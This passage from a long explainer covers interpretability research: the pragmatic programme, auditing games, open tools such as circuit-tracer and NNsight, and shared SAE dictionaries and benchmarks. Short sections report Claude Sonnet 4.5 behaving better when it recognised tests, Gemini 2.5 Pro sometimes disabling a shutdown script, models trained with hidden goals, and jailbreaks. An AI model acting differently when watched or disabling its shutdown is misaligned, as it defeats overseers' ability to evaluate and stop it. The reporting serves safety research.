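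Astral Codex Ten describes the same disappointment across the field. Tens of millions of dollars came in after the 2023 breakthrough, but by 2024 and 2025 methods that had worked on tiny networks were failing on real language models. Attempts to put the results to practical use, such as detecting lies, generally did no better than simpler methods.

### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's team now starts with a problem in AI safety, tries the simplest method that might solve it, and develops a new method only when existing ones fail. The eventual aim, which Smith and colleagues call a North Star, usually concerns future models, so the researchers measure progress towards it using a proxy task on a present-day model.

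Their favourite example comes from Lindsey's team. In Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

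This is good evidence that work on a model's internals can be useful, because the ordinary tests had stopped working and the researchers partly repaired them despite a very incomplete understanding of the model. Interpreting the 8 per cent takes care, though, since subtracting a direction can have side effects unrelated to tests. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out the bad behaviour. Experienced people had to do a lot of unstructured experimenting to find the right one.

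Probes are another modest success. Nanda and his colleagues tested whether a probe could detect a harmful request disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often worked, but the model still represented the request as harmful, and the probe could detect this even for new kinds of jailbreak. When Wiblin quoted a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, Nanda replied that the figure was technically true but would impress people more than it should, because nobody had yet had much opportunity to attack the probe itself.

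Sometimes the pragmatic approach doesn't involve the model's internals. In one test Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and was told that it would be shut down before the end. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Smith and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. Once they made clear that shutdown took precedence, it always complied.

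An interpretability team did this work, but it hardly counts as interpretability in the sense of looking inside a model. Smith and colleagues say that their programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that they don't much care what it is called. If every team did the same, the number of people working on model internals could fall while AI safety as a whole gained.

Whether the field has too few researchers also depends on the topic. Smith and colleagues think researchers can have a large effect much more easily by studying reasoning models than SAEs, which many people have already worked on. They gave SAEs a lower priority in their own research because the method didn't seem useful enough to justify so much of the field's effort. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* puts pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60 FTEs.

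### The auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more direct test of whether interpretability tools help. They used further training to give a language model a hidden goal, then had several teams who didn't know the goal compete to find it first. Only some of the teams could use an SAE.

Most teams eventually found it, and a team with the SAE won. According to Nanda, that team's one member in New York finished before colleagues on the West Coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team, which did worse.

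Nanda thinks this is close to what he wants from the field, because the question was whether a model has a goal that its users don't know about. But the result comes from one model and a few teams. The winner may simply have been very skilled, and what happened to the Pacific coast team suggests that it matters a great deal who is on a team. The experiment also can't show how often the tools would find a goal that arose on its own in training. Repeating the game with many goals, and assigning the tools at random, would give a much better estimate of what interpretability adds. This would require many people who know how to use the tools, which is a reason to train more of them.

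### Objections from both sides

Critics of the pragmatic programme disagree about its flaws. One commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected to choosing research by its expected effect within ten years. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans that promised quick results. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* grants that slow research into how networks work is hard to defend when time seems short, but calls the pragmatic alternative "quietly broken".

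Goodfire also defends basic research and says the field wouldn't exist without it. It reports that it has halved a language model's hallucinations and found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. The company made these claims about its own technology while announcing a funding round. If they are true, they are evidence that a deeper understanding of models can also bring practical benefits soon.

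A different commenter thought the field had already received too much. This commenter had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, and included work on strengthening society's defences. They called the disappointing outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah. Smith and colleagues' own disappointment supports part of this criticism. The Sonnet 4.5 audit counts against the rest, unless the same researchers would have achieved more elsewhere, which is possible but hard to know.

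New results may also change how tractable interpretability seems. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay arguing that networks are far easier to read than most researchers believe. He reconsidered a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and concluded that it detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

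In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance is a smaller worry than how generously he counts several meanings as one.

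Cammarata's preliminary figure for Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model, is about 90 per cent. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable. Nanda worries that researchers could understand much of what each neuron does and still miss what a combination of neurons does. His objection seems right, since a dangerous plan is unlikely to be represented by a single neuron. Cammarata's result would still increase k if others confirm it, because it would give researchers a better starting point.

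The field should probably be larger. It has had enough practical successes to show that more people could do useful work, and it is small largely because teachers and access are scarce. The case for growth is strongest for supervisors, outside researchers who can examine frontier models, and research whose success can be checked. It is much weaker for another hundred people working on small improvements to SAEs.

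### Research by AI agents

AI systems already do some of the work, so a headcount understates how much research the field can do. For example, a person labelling Anthropic's 30 million features from one model, at one minute each, would need 500,000 hours. That is about 250 working years, or roughly the whole field's labour for a year. Amodei describes how Anthropic gave much of this task to another AI system. Cammarata also used modern AI tools when he revisited GPT-2 XL.

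Labelling is repetitive, and AI systems could do more than that as research agents, which plan and run a series of experiments by themselves. Smith and colleagues say that some kinds of investigation are now systematic enough for agents to carry out. They also suggest testing agents in auditing games, where the researchers know the hidden goal and can tell whether the agent has found it. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer beforehand, so agents could produce plausible explanations much faster than a few hundred people can check them. That would make experienced researchers more valuable.

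More research per person doesn't necessarily help interpretability catch up with new models, either. Boise State Public Radio notes that Anthropic also uses AI to speed up model development. If agents doubled the pace of both, interpretability would still be behind, and researchers would have half as much time to understand each model.

Agents also have to be trustworthy, because a deceptive model would be a poor auditor of its successor. Nanda hopes that if researchers can establish that an early system isn't sabotaging their work, its help may let them be more confident about the next generation. He said he wasn't sure, and called it "really complicated".

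## Open software for examining models

Studying a model's activations requires software that can interrupt the model partway through its computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that most machine learning software is little help because its developers optimised it for training models rather than examining trained ones. Interpretability libraries run a model, record its activations at chosen points, let the researcher change them, and show how the output changes. The best-known libraries are free, and a handful of people maintain them.

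### Interrupting a model

Most libraries use hooks. A hook is a short piece of the researcher's code that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen point and can copy or overwrite the activations there. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a 12-line example using Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The code gives the model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last word. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

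Another common experiment is activation patching, in which the researcher copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model gives Paris as the capital of France and Rome as the capital of Italy. If copying one layer's activations from the France run into the Italy run changes the answer to Paris, those activations carried the information about the country. Repeating this for each layer shows which layers carry that information.

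Researchers used to write hooks by hand for each model, which was tedious partly because developers name the parts of their models differently. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that GPT-2's and Llama's layers have different names on Hugging Face, the usual source of open-weight models and the code that runs them. An experiment written for one model therefore fails on the other.

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens, which rebuilt every supported model to a common design so that researchers could write an experiment once and run it on all of them. *reward-lens* (2026) calls it the "de-facto substrate" of interpretability research on language models. But somebody had to rebuild each new architecture by hand, and the copy could differ slightly from the original.

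Nanda stopped working on TransformerLens some time ago. Bryce Meyer ran it until February 2026, when Jonah Larson, a software engineer, became the primary maintainer. Funding has been modest. On Manifund, a site for requesting small grants, Meyer requested $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he mentors. Nanda paid for two months, and Meyer later reported having funding for full-time development until the end of 2025.

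NNsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, leaves the original model unchanged. It records the researcher's instructions as a separate graph of operations and carries them out while the model runs. Because the instructions are separate, a researcher can write them on a laptop and send them to a remote computer that already has the model loaded.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs such computers, which can greatly reduce the hardware researchers need. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte and needs at least 14 of the 80-gigabyte processors found in well-equipped laboratories. NDIF keeps one copy of a model loaded and lets many people share it, without one person's changes affecting anyone else's results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, which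 needs a separate copy of the model for each user. In their tests, NDIF was faster than a researcher's own allocation on a computing cluster for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern $9 million for NDIF, which runs on a computing cluster at the University of Illinois that NSF also supports. NDIF does not open up closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer the same kind of access without revealing their models' parameters, but companies would have to choose to do so.

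TransformerLens has since adopted NNsight's basic approach. Version 3.0, announced in April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), wraps the Hugging Face model in a common set of names instead of rebuilding it. It supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, though the project has checked only some of them from end to end. The previous version supported about two dozen model families when it came out.

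### Finding features and connecting them

SAELens is a library for training sparse autoencoders and loading ones that others have trained. It saves groups from writing their own training code, as do two similar libraries, dictionary_learning and sparsify. David Chanin develops SAELens for Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia.

To label a feature, someone first has to run the model and its SAE over a large body of text to find the passages that activate the feature. Neuronpedia does this once and publishes the results, so a reader can look up a feature in seconds. Johnny Lin, who leads the project, announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that anyone could have the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of its data for free. Decode takes donations from the public, and Chanin is one of the listed donors.

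Circuit-tracer draws attribution graphs. Anthropic published its method for making them in March 2025 without code that outsiders could use, then released circuit-tracer two months later. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as participants in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which paid for the work, and Decode built the version on Neuronpedia, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

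*Circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before its release, several libraries could train the networks that extract features, but only one could connect the features into circuits, and nobody had used open software to do this on a model larger than 2 billion parameters. Because of this shortage, there was plenty of research on individual features and very little on how they interact. Circuit-tracer handles models of up to 14 billion parameters.

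### From Dallas to Austin

Hanna and colleagues demonstrate the library on Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The prompt is "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the right answer is Austin. They want to find out whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas or has simply learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

Each layer of the model has two parts. The attention part moves information between words, and the other part processes each word separately. The researcher loads the model together with a set of transcoders, which imitate the second part. A transcoder converts the activations h that enter this part into a list of features

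z = f(W₁h + b₁),

where f removes negative values, and predicts what comes out as W₂z + b₂. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ come from training. Hanna and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features in total, of which only a small fraction are active on any one prompt.

The model then reads the prompt, and circuit-tracer selects the likeliest next words. It takes either the top ten or as many as are needed to cover 95 per cent of the probability, whichever is fewer. For each of these words and each active feature, it works out what the earlier features contributed. This would normally be difficult, because a model's computation isn't a simple sum. Circuit-tracer gets round the problem by holding the attention pattern, and a few other steps, at the values they had on this prompt. The input to a feature t is then

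pₜ = constant + Σₛ cₛₜ,

where cₛₜ is the contribution from an earlier word or feature s. A single backward pass through the model gives all the contributions to t. An older method switched off the features one at a time, so a prompt with 10,000 active features needed 10,000 runs of the model.

These contributions are the arrows of the attribution graph. The full graph is too dense to read, so the software removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the answer. The researcher then labels the remaining features and groups similar ones, still mostly by hand. In the graph that Hanna and colleagues saved, the group named "Texas" contains six features, each from a different layer.

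The finished graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations that followed up Anthropic's work in August 2025, report that the "Texas" features activate "say Austin" features, which make the model more likely to produce the word "Austin". They also found shortcuts that run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". So Gemma-2-2B seems to use the path through "Texas" and the direct shortcuts at the same time.

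To test the role of the "Texas" features, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph for a prompt about Oakland and found the corresponding "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their original values. If these features determine which state's capital the model names, its answer should now be Sacramento.

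It did. The model's probabilities for the next word, for a prompt worded "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", were:

| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | not in top five | 30.3% |
| San | not in top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the "Texas" features can control the answer, but weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute, since multiplying features by −4 or 10 probably pushes them far outside their usual range. Austin's remaining 8.7 per cent probability might come from the shortcuts, but the experiment can't confirm this because it changed two sets of features at once. A cleaner test would set the "Texas" features to zero, leave the "California" features unchanged and measure how much of Austin's probability remains.

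Hanna and colleagues also reproduced a result about languages. Given the Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays", Gemma-2-2B normally continues in Spanish, with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they reversed the "Spanish" features, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". Anthropic had reported both findings on its own models, so the software let outsiders check whether they also held for a model anyone can download.

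Circuit-tracer holds attention fixed, so its attribution graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) presents an extension by the OpenMOSS group that adds features for attention, and shows a new version of the Dallas graph made with it. The transcoders also make errors, which the graphs include as separate nodes. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases these errors are so prevalent that nobody can trace the important circuits.

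A graph also covers only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers in a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the small network Nanda studied. Attribution graphs of the same task show something like a lookup table, with different features for different combinations of numbers, so a researcher who used only these graphs might never suspect that the helix existed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up the helix because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

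### Popularity and progress

By August 2025, people had generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia, about 100 a day since the release of circuit-tracer. As of April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers that used its service. On Manifund, a supporter of TransformerLens counted more than 500 public code repositories that depend on it, including some from Meta's researchers and the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research.

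Most of these projects keep their code on GitHub, where users can give a project a star. SAELens had about 1,000 stars in November 2025, according to Decode Research's page there. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* lists 951 for NNsight in August 2026, and Ecosyste.ms lists 794 for Neuronpedia in April 2026. The three projects seem about equally well known, but a star takes one click and doesn't mean the user has run the software.

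The other figures are better, but none of them measures progress. Someone can generate a graph out of curiosity and do nothing more with it. The ARENA course teaches TransformerLens, so some of the 500 repositories may contain course exercises rather than research. The field was also growing during these years, which would have increased the use of any tool, even a bad one. A paper that used NNsight might have appeared without it, either a month later or on the same day using a different library.

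Speed tests offer little help in choosing between libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NNsight with TransformerLens and two other libraries on the same machine. All four took about the same time to patch activations in two of the three models tested. TransformerLens took roughly three times as long to load a model, but this adds only seconds to a project whose months go into choosing a question and interpreting the results.

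A fairer test is whether people can now do something they couldn't do before. Circuit-tracer does fairly well, since it made circuit research possible on larger open models and for people who don't program. But EleutherAI wrote a separate library for attribution graphs and Goodfire built its own version internally, so well-staffed groups would evidently have had the method anyway. The benefit goes mainly to students and small groups, which is also why Nanda supports such tools. He has disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit from the work on TransformerLens, but his argument fits what happened with circuit-tracer.

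Researchers could measure the benefit by giving two similar groups of students the same question about a model, providing only one group with the library, and comparing how long they took and how often they were right. It is reasonable to believe that the tools speed up research, but without such an experiment nobody can say by how much.

### When a shared tool goes wrong

Decode Research, which runs both SAELens and Neuronpedia, had two full-time equivalents in McAleese's 2025 count. TransformerLens has relied heavily on one maintainer at a time. The handover from Meyer to Larson went well because Larson had worked with Meyer before and had contributed to the project for some months, but a volunteer with the same skills may not be available next time. NDIF is better funded. Its $9 million grant is 300 times the $30,000 that Meyer set as his full funding goal on Manifund for the rest of 2025.

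The tools also depend on each other. Circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens by default, with NNsight as an alternative, and Neuronpedia uses circuit-tracer, SAELens and NNsight. All of them depend on Hugging Face's software, whose developers also serve many other users.

Dumas reports that a 2025 change to that software caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Before version 4.54, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned a tuple with the activations as its first item. From that version on, they returned the activations directly. Old code that took the first item would still run, but it could now get the activations for only the first prompt in a batch. An error message would have been much better, because a researcher who gets a plausible number has no reason to look for a mistake.

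Dumas's library, nnterp, detected the problem on the first day. It gives corresponding parts of different models the same names. Whenever it loads a model, it tests whether the activations have the expected shape and whether changing them affects the output. Dumas describes these tests as sanity checks, not a guarantee.

Neuronpedia made a broader comparison, checking the outputs of interp-engine, the software that now runs its website, against those of other interpretability software for more than 50 models. Lin's *Introducing* (2026) reports that Neuronpedia's staff found and helped to fix several incorrect outputs in the other programs. This is worrying for anyone who published with those programs before the fixes. It is also an argument for shared software, because a mistake in a student's private code might never be found.

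TransformerLens used to simplify a model's parameters when loading them, to make them easier to analyse. Version 3.0 leaves the parameters unchanged unless the researcher turns on a compatibility mode. Repeating an old experiment in the new version could therefore produce different activations without either version being wrong.

### What the tools make easy

Larson says adding new models was the biggest difficulty with the older TransformerLens. Support for new models came late, and requests for particular ones piled up. Wrapping a model's original code makes adding it much easier, and Larson is working on a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter it needs. A person would still have to check that the adapter reads the right activations.

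Researchers also choose small models because they are convenient. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model each studied. They measured the models' capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent, even though much better open-weight models had become available. The papers come from a 2024 review, so the proportion may have changed.

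Circuit tracing also tends to steer researchers towards small models. Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of graphics memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 for larger models. Google's free Colab service provides just enough for Gemma-2-2B, and Neuronpedia at first offered only that model and one with 4 billion parameters. Researchers with no budget will naturally choose one of these, and may then study a question that such a weak model can answer. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the behaviour they found in small models was often less "exciting" than what Anthropic had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

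The situation is improving for methods that only read or change activations. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neuronpedia now uses NNsight to run Llama 3.3 70B, and that circuit-tracer can now work with any model that runs on Hugging Face's software. But circuit-tracer still needs transcoders trained for the model, and these are expensive to train for a large one. For Gemma-2-2B, researchers could use a set from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

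Some questions don't fit the standard tools. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores answers. Many of TransformerLens's functions assume that a model outputs probabilities for the next word, but a reward model outputs only a score. *reward-lens* describes how its developers had to rewrite the standard methods, and even the hooks, before they could study such models. Reward models matter for safety because they influence what a chatbot learns to say, but a student with three months for a project would have good reason to pick a topic that existing software supports.

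## Shared models, trained dictionaries, datasets and benchmarks

Even with free software, a small team still needs materials such as the transcoders that circuit-tracer uses. Most students can't train their own, so they depend on models, test questions and trained dictionaries that a richer group has released for free. A trained dictionary is the set of features that a trained SAE or transcoder provides.

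### The cost of making a dictionary

To train an SAE, a researcher runs a model over a large body of text and collects its activations. The disk space they need is

storage = tokens × activation width × bytes per number × places recorded.

A token is one fragment of text, the width is the number of entries in each list of activations, and the places are the points in the model where the researcher records. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. A billion tokens, recorded once per layer at two bytes per number, come to

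10⁹ × 2,304 × 2 × 26 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

That is 120 terabytes, enough to fill sixty laptops with two-terabyte drives.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained a large public collection of SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. The team recorded activations at three places in every layer, using four bytes per number. Recording 8 billion tokens this way from Gemma 2 2B would take between 5 and 6 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The project also covered two larger models, and the team stored about 22 petabytes in total.

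The team stored the activations, rather than saving space by discarding them after use, because they wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings without running the language model again each time. They estimated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. For the 9-billion-parameter model, an SAE trains so fast that the disks had to supply more than a gigabyte of activations per second, so the team had several training runs share each read.

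An SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Gemma 2 2B has about 75 million parameters and fits in a 300-megabyte file, while the activations used to train it took up 37 terabytes. A student can download the file in a few minutes and start using it to study the model.

### Dictionaries anyone can download

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the Gemma 2 models, in August 2024. It covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions and a few layers of the 27-billion one. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, and more than 30 million features, though many of them probably overlap. Making it took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Anthropic had found a similar number of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but outsiders couldn't experiment with them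 because they didn't have the model.

The SAEs are licensed under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone copy and adapt them, even commercially, as long as they give credit. Gemma 2 has a custom licence from Google. The SAEs are of little use without the model, so users have to comply with both licences.

The OpenMOSS group released a similar collection, Llama Scope, in October 2024, with 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Google DeepMind then made a much bigger one for its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement published on 19 December, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as before. It credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucinations, on secret knowledge in models, and on training safer models. This is the company's assessment of its own release, but outside groups did use the dictionaries,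 including the makers of both benchmarks described below.

Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer, as well as versions for Google's chat models. To train the chat versions, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, 2025) took users' prompts from two collections that other people had made public, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, had Gemma answer them, and used the resulting activations.

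Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders for other people to use on only the two smallest models. A cross-layer transcoder connects each layer to itself and to every later layer, so a model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 sets of connections. The 1-billion-parameter model has 26 layers and needs 351 sets, while the largest model has 62 layers and would need 1,953.

Neuronpedia hosts explanations that label the features in both releases. McDougall and colleagues describe how an AI model can write and grade such explanations. The model first receives texts that activate a feature and some that don't, and proposes what the feature means. It then receives its explanation and a shuffled set of texts, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The more accurately it does this, the higher the feature's score.

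### Models made for study

EleutherAI's Pythia models, released in 2023, include versions saved throughout training, whereas most open-weight models are released only in their final version. Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 saved versions of each, and all were trained on the same public text in the same order. Researchers can use them to find out when an induction head first appears, and whether it appears at the same point in training in a larger model. At two bytes per parameter, all 154 versions of the 160-million-parameter model take up about 49 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, while those of the largest model take up 3.7 terabytes.

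The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has released its OLMo models with their training text, training code and saved versions since 2024. A researcher who finds an odd feature in OLMo can search the training text for passages that might have produced it, which nobody outside Google can do with Gemma. Pythia and OLMo are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use.

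A new method is easier to test on a model when researchers already know what the method should find. Anthropic's auditing game used a model with a hidden goal for this purpose. Other researchers train models to contain a particular circuit, then check whether a method finds it. A method that finds a planted circuit might still miss one that arose in ordinary training, but if it can't find the planted one, there is little reason to trust it on other models.

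### Scoring circuits

Researchers who invent a method for finding circuits tend to demonstrate it on a task where it works well. Because they also choose different models and measures of success, it is hard to tell which method is better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tries to fix this with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests methods on the same questions and models, using the same measures of success. The benchmark keeps some test questions private so that researchers can't tune their methods to them.

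One of the tasks is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The others are two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt has a fixed partner with some detail changed, and the choice of partner affects what the experiment measures. If the partner sentence swaps Mary and John, the experiment measures how the model comes to predict Mary rather than John, but if it contains a random name, it measures how the model comes to predict Mary rather than that name.

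To score a circuit, the software runs the model on the original prompt but gives every component outside the circuit the activations it had on the partner. Let m be how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the partner's. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit)).

Suppose the full model scores 4, where positive scores favour "Mary" and negative scores favour "John". It scores −4 with every component replaced and 2 with only the circuit intact. Then f = (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75, so the circuit recovers three quarters of the behaviour.

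A method could get a high f by including nearly the whole model. The benchmark therefore measures f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections upwards. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer. The other score is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes, and zero at best.

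The table gives this second score for the sentences about Mary and John. The last column shows how well each method ranked the connections of a known circuit above the rest, in a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. A perfect score is 1, and about 0.5 is expected by chance.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama 3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
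| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution by whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average. It estimates the effect of replacing each connection's activations from the slope of m, averaged over a few steps between the two prompts, without rerunning the model for each replacement. Methods that select whole components do worse because selecting a component includes all its outgoing connections, which makes the circuit large.

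Exact patching, which measures each connection's effect directly, beat the other methods on GPT-2 but unexpectedly failed on Qwen-2.5 and on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. It also tests connections one at a time, and those results poorly predict what happens when many change together.

The information flow routes method looks for components whose outputs resemble later inputs, without changing anything in the model. It ranked the known circuit as well as EAP-IG-inputs did, but its circuits for Llama 3.1 reproduced the model's behaviour less well than random circuits did. A method's rank therefore depends a lot on the model and the score, and a paper that reported only one of these columns could have made almost any method look good or bad.

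Later researchers don't have to rerun all this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) introduces its own variant of these methods and compares its results on Llama 3.1 with scores copied from the original benchmark. Reusing the scores saves work and prevents researchers from setting up competing methods badly.

### Scoring features

The benchmark's other half tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as whether an addition requires carrying a one. Suppose a researcher thinks that certain features hold this information. The software runs the model on 17 + 25, which requires a carry, but replaces the values of those features with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the researcher is right, the model should leave out the carry and answer 32 instead of 42.

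No method did well on this. Results were no better than chance for Gemma 2 2B and showed only faint signs of success for Llama 3.1. The models may not carry a one at all, or they may represent the carry in a way none of the methods can capture.

The tests on facts about cities were more successful. A method passes if it can change one fact that the model associates with a city, such as its country, without changing the model's answers about other facts. On Llama 3.1, the average success rate for countries was 58 per cent for a method called distributed alignment search, 53 per cent for selected neurons and 50 per cent for selected SAE features. Distributed alignment search's lead is unsurprising, because it learns a new set of directions from examples of what it has to find. The comparison with neurons is more damaging to SAEs, because researchers invented them to improve on neurons and SAE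 features generally failed to do so across the benchmark's tasks.

The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so the result might be specific to those two collections. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. Their work gives some reason to think the result is partly specific to the two collections.

Designers of SAEs had mostly judged their work by how accurately the SAE reconstructs an activation from a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large SAE could score perfectly on this measure yet explain nothing, because it could have a separate feature for every possible activation and use only one at a time. Their other measures are closer to what researchers want. One tests whether removing a few features makes the model forget biology while keeping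 its other knowledge. Another takes a classifier that has learned to rely partly on gender when identifying people's professions, and tests whether removing a few SAE features eliminates this bias.

Another measure detects feature absorption. All pigs are mammals, so an SAE can use one fewer active feature on texts about pigs if its "pig" feature also represents "mammal". The feature that looks like "mammal" then means "mammal, except pigs". Similarly, a feature for words beginning with S might activate on 95 per cent of them and miss an arbitrary 5 per cent.

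The Matryoshka SAE design did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption and a version of the test about cities. During training, the first part of its list of features must reconstruct the activation without the rest, which encourages it to keep general concepts whole. It did slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measure, so anyone relying on that measure alone would have rejected it. Google DeepMind used the Matryoshka method for Gemma Scope 2 and says it resolves certain flaws in the original Gemma Scope. Three people worked on both SAEBench and Gemma Scope 2, which may have helped the benchmark's results influence the choice of method.

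Simpler methods outperformed SAEs on several SAEBench tasks, and even the best SAE design may be the wrong tool for a given job.

### Inherited flaws

If ten papers use the same dictionary and its "mammal" feature misses pigs, all ten will share that error. Their agreement will be weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it will come from a single training run at Google DeepMind. Training also starts from random numbers, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features.

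Relying on private dictionaries would be worse in some ways, because each would have its own flaws and probably nobody would examine any of them closely. Researchers found the flaws in Gemma Scope because so many people could look at it. Sharing also makes findings easier to check. A researcher can repeat an analysis with an SAE of a different size or sparsity from the same release, and Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs that differ only in their random starting point. A result that holds across several of these SAEs is much less likely to be an accident of one dictionary. Testing it on Llama as well takes longer but gives better evidence.

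Dependence on one supplier is harder to fix, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made SAEs a lower priority in its own research and few other groups could pay for a third Gemma Scope.

### A few small models

Like the software, shared materials steer researchers towards a few small models. The largest model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on only one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and the 160-million-parameter Pythia. GPT-2, one of the most thoroughly studied models, does well on the benchmark's sentences about Mary and John but scores between 0 and 10 per cent on each of its other tasks. Researchers may therefore learn little about models that can do arithmetic from studying a circuit in GPT-2.

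There is a good argument for some concentration, because findings about one model can build on each other and researchers can hardly compare methods if they all use different models. Mueller and colleagues also reply that their benchmark is an improvement, since earlier papers introducing methods tended to use only one or two models and tasks. They deliberately included two tasks that the field had hardly studied.

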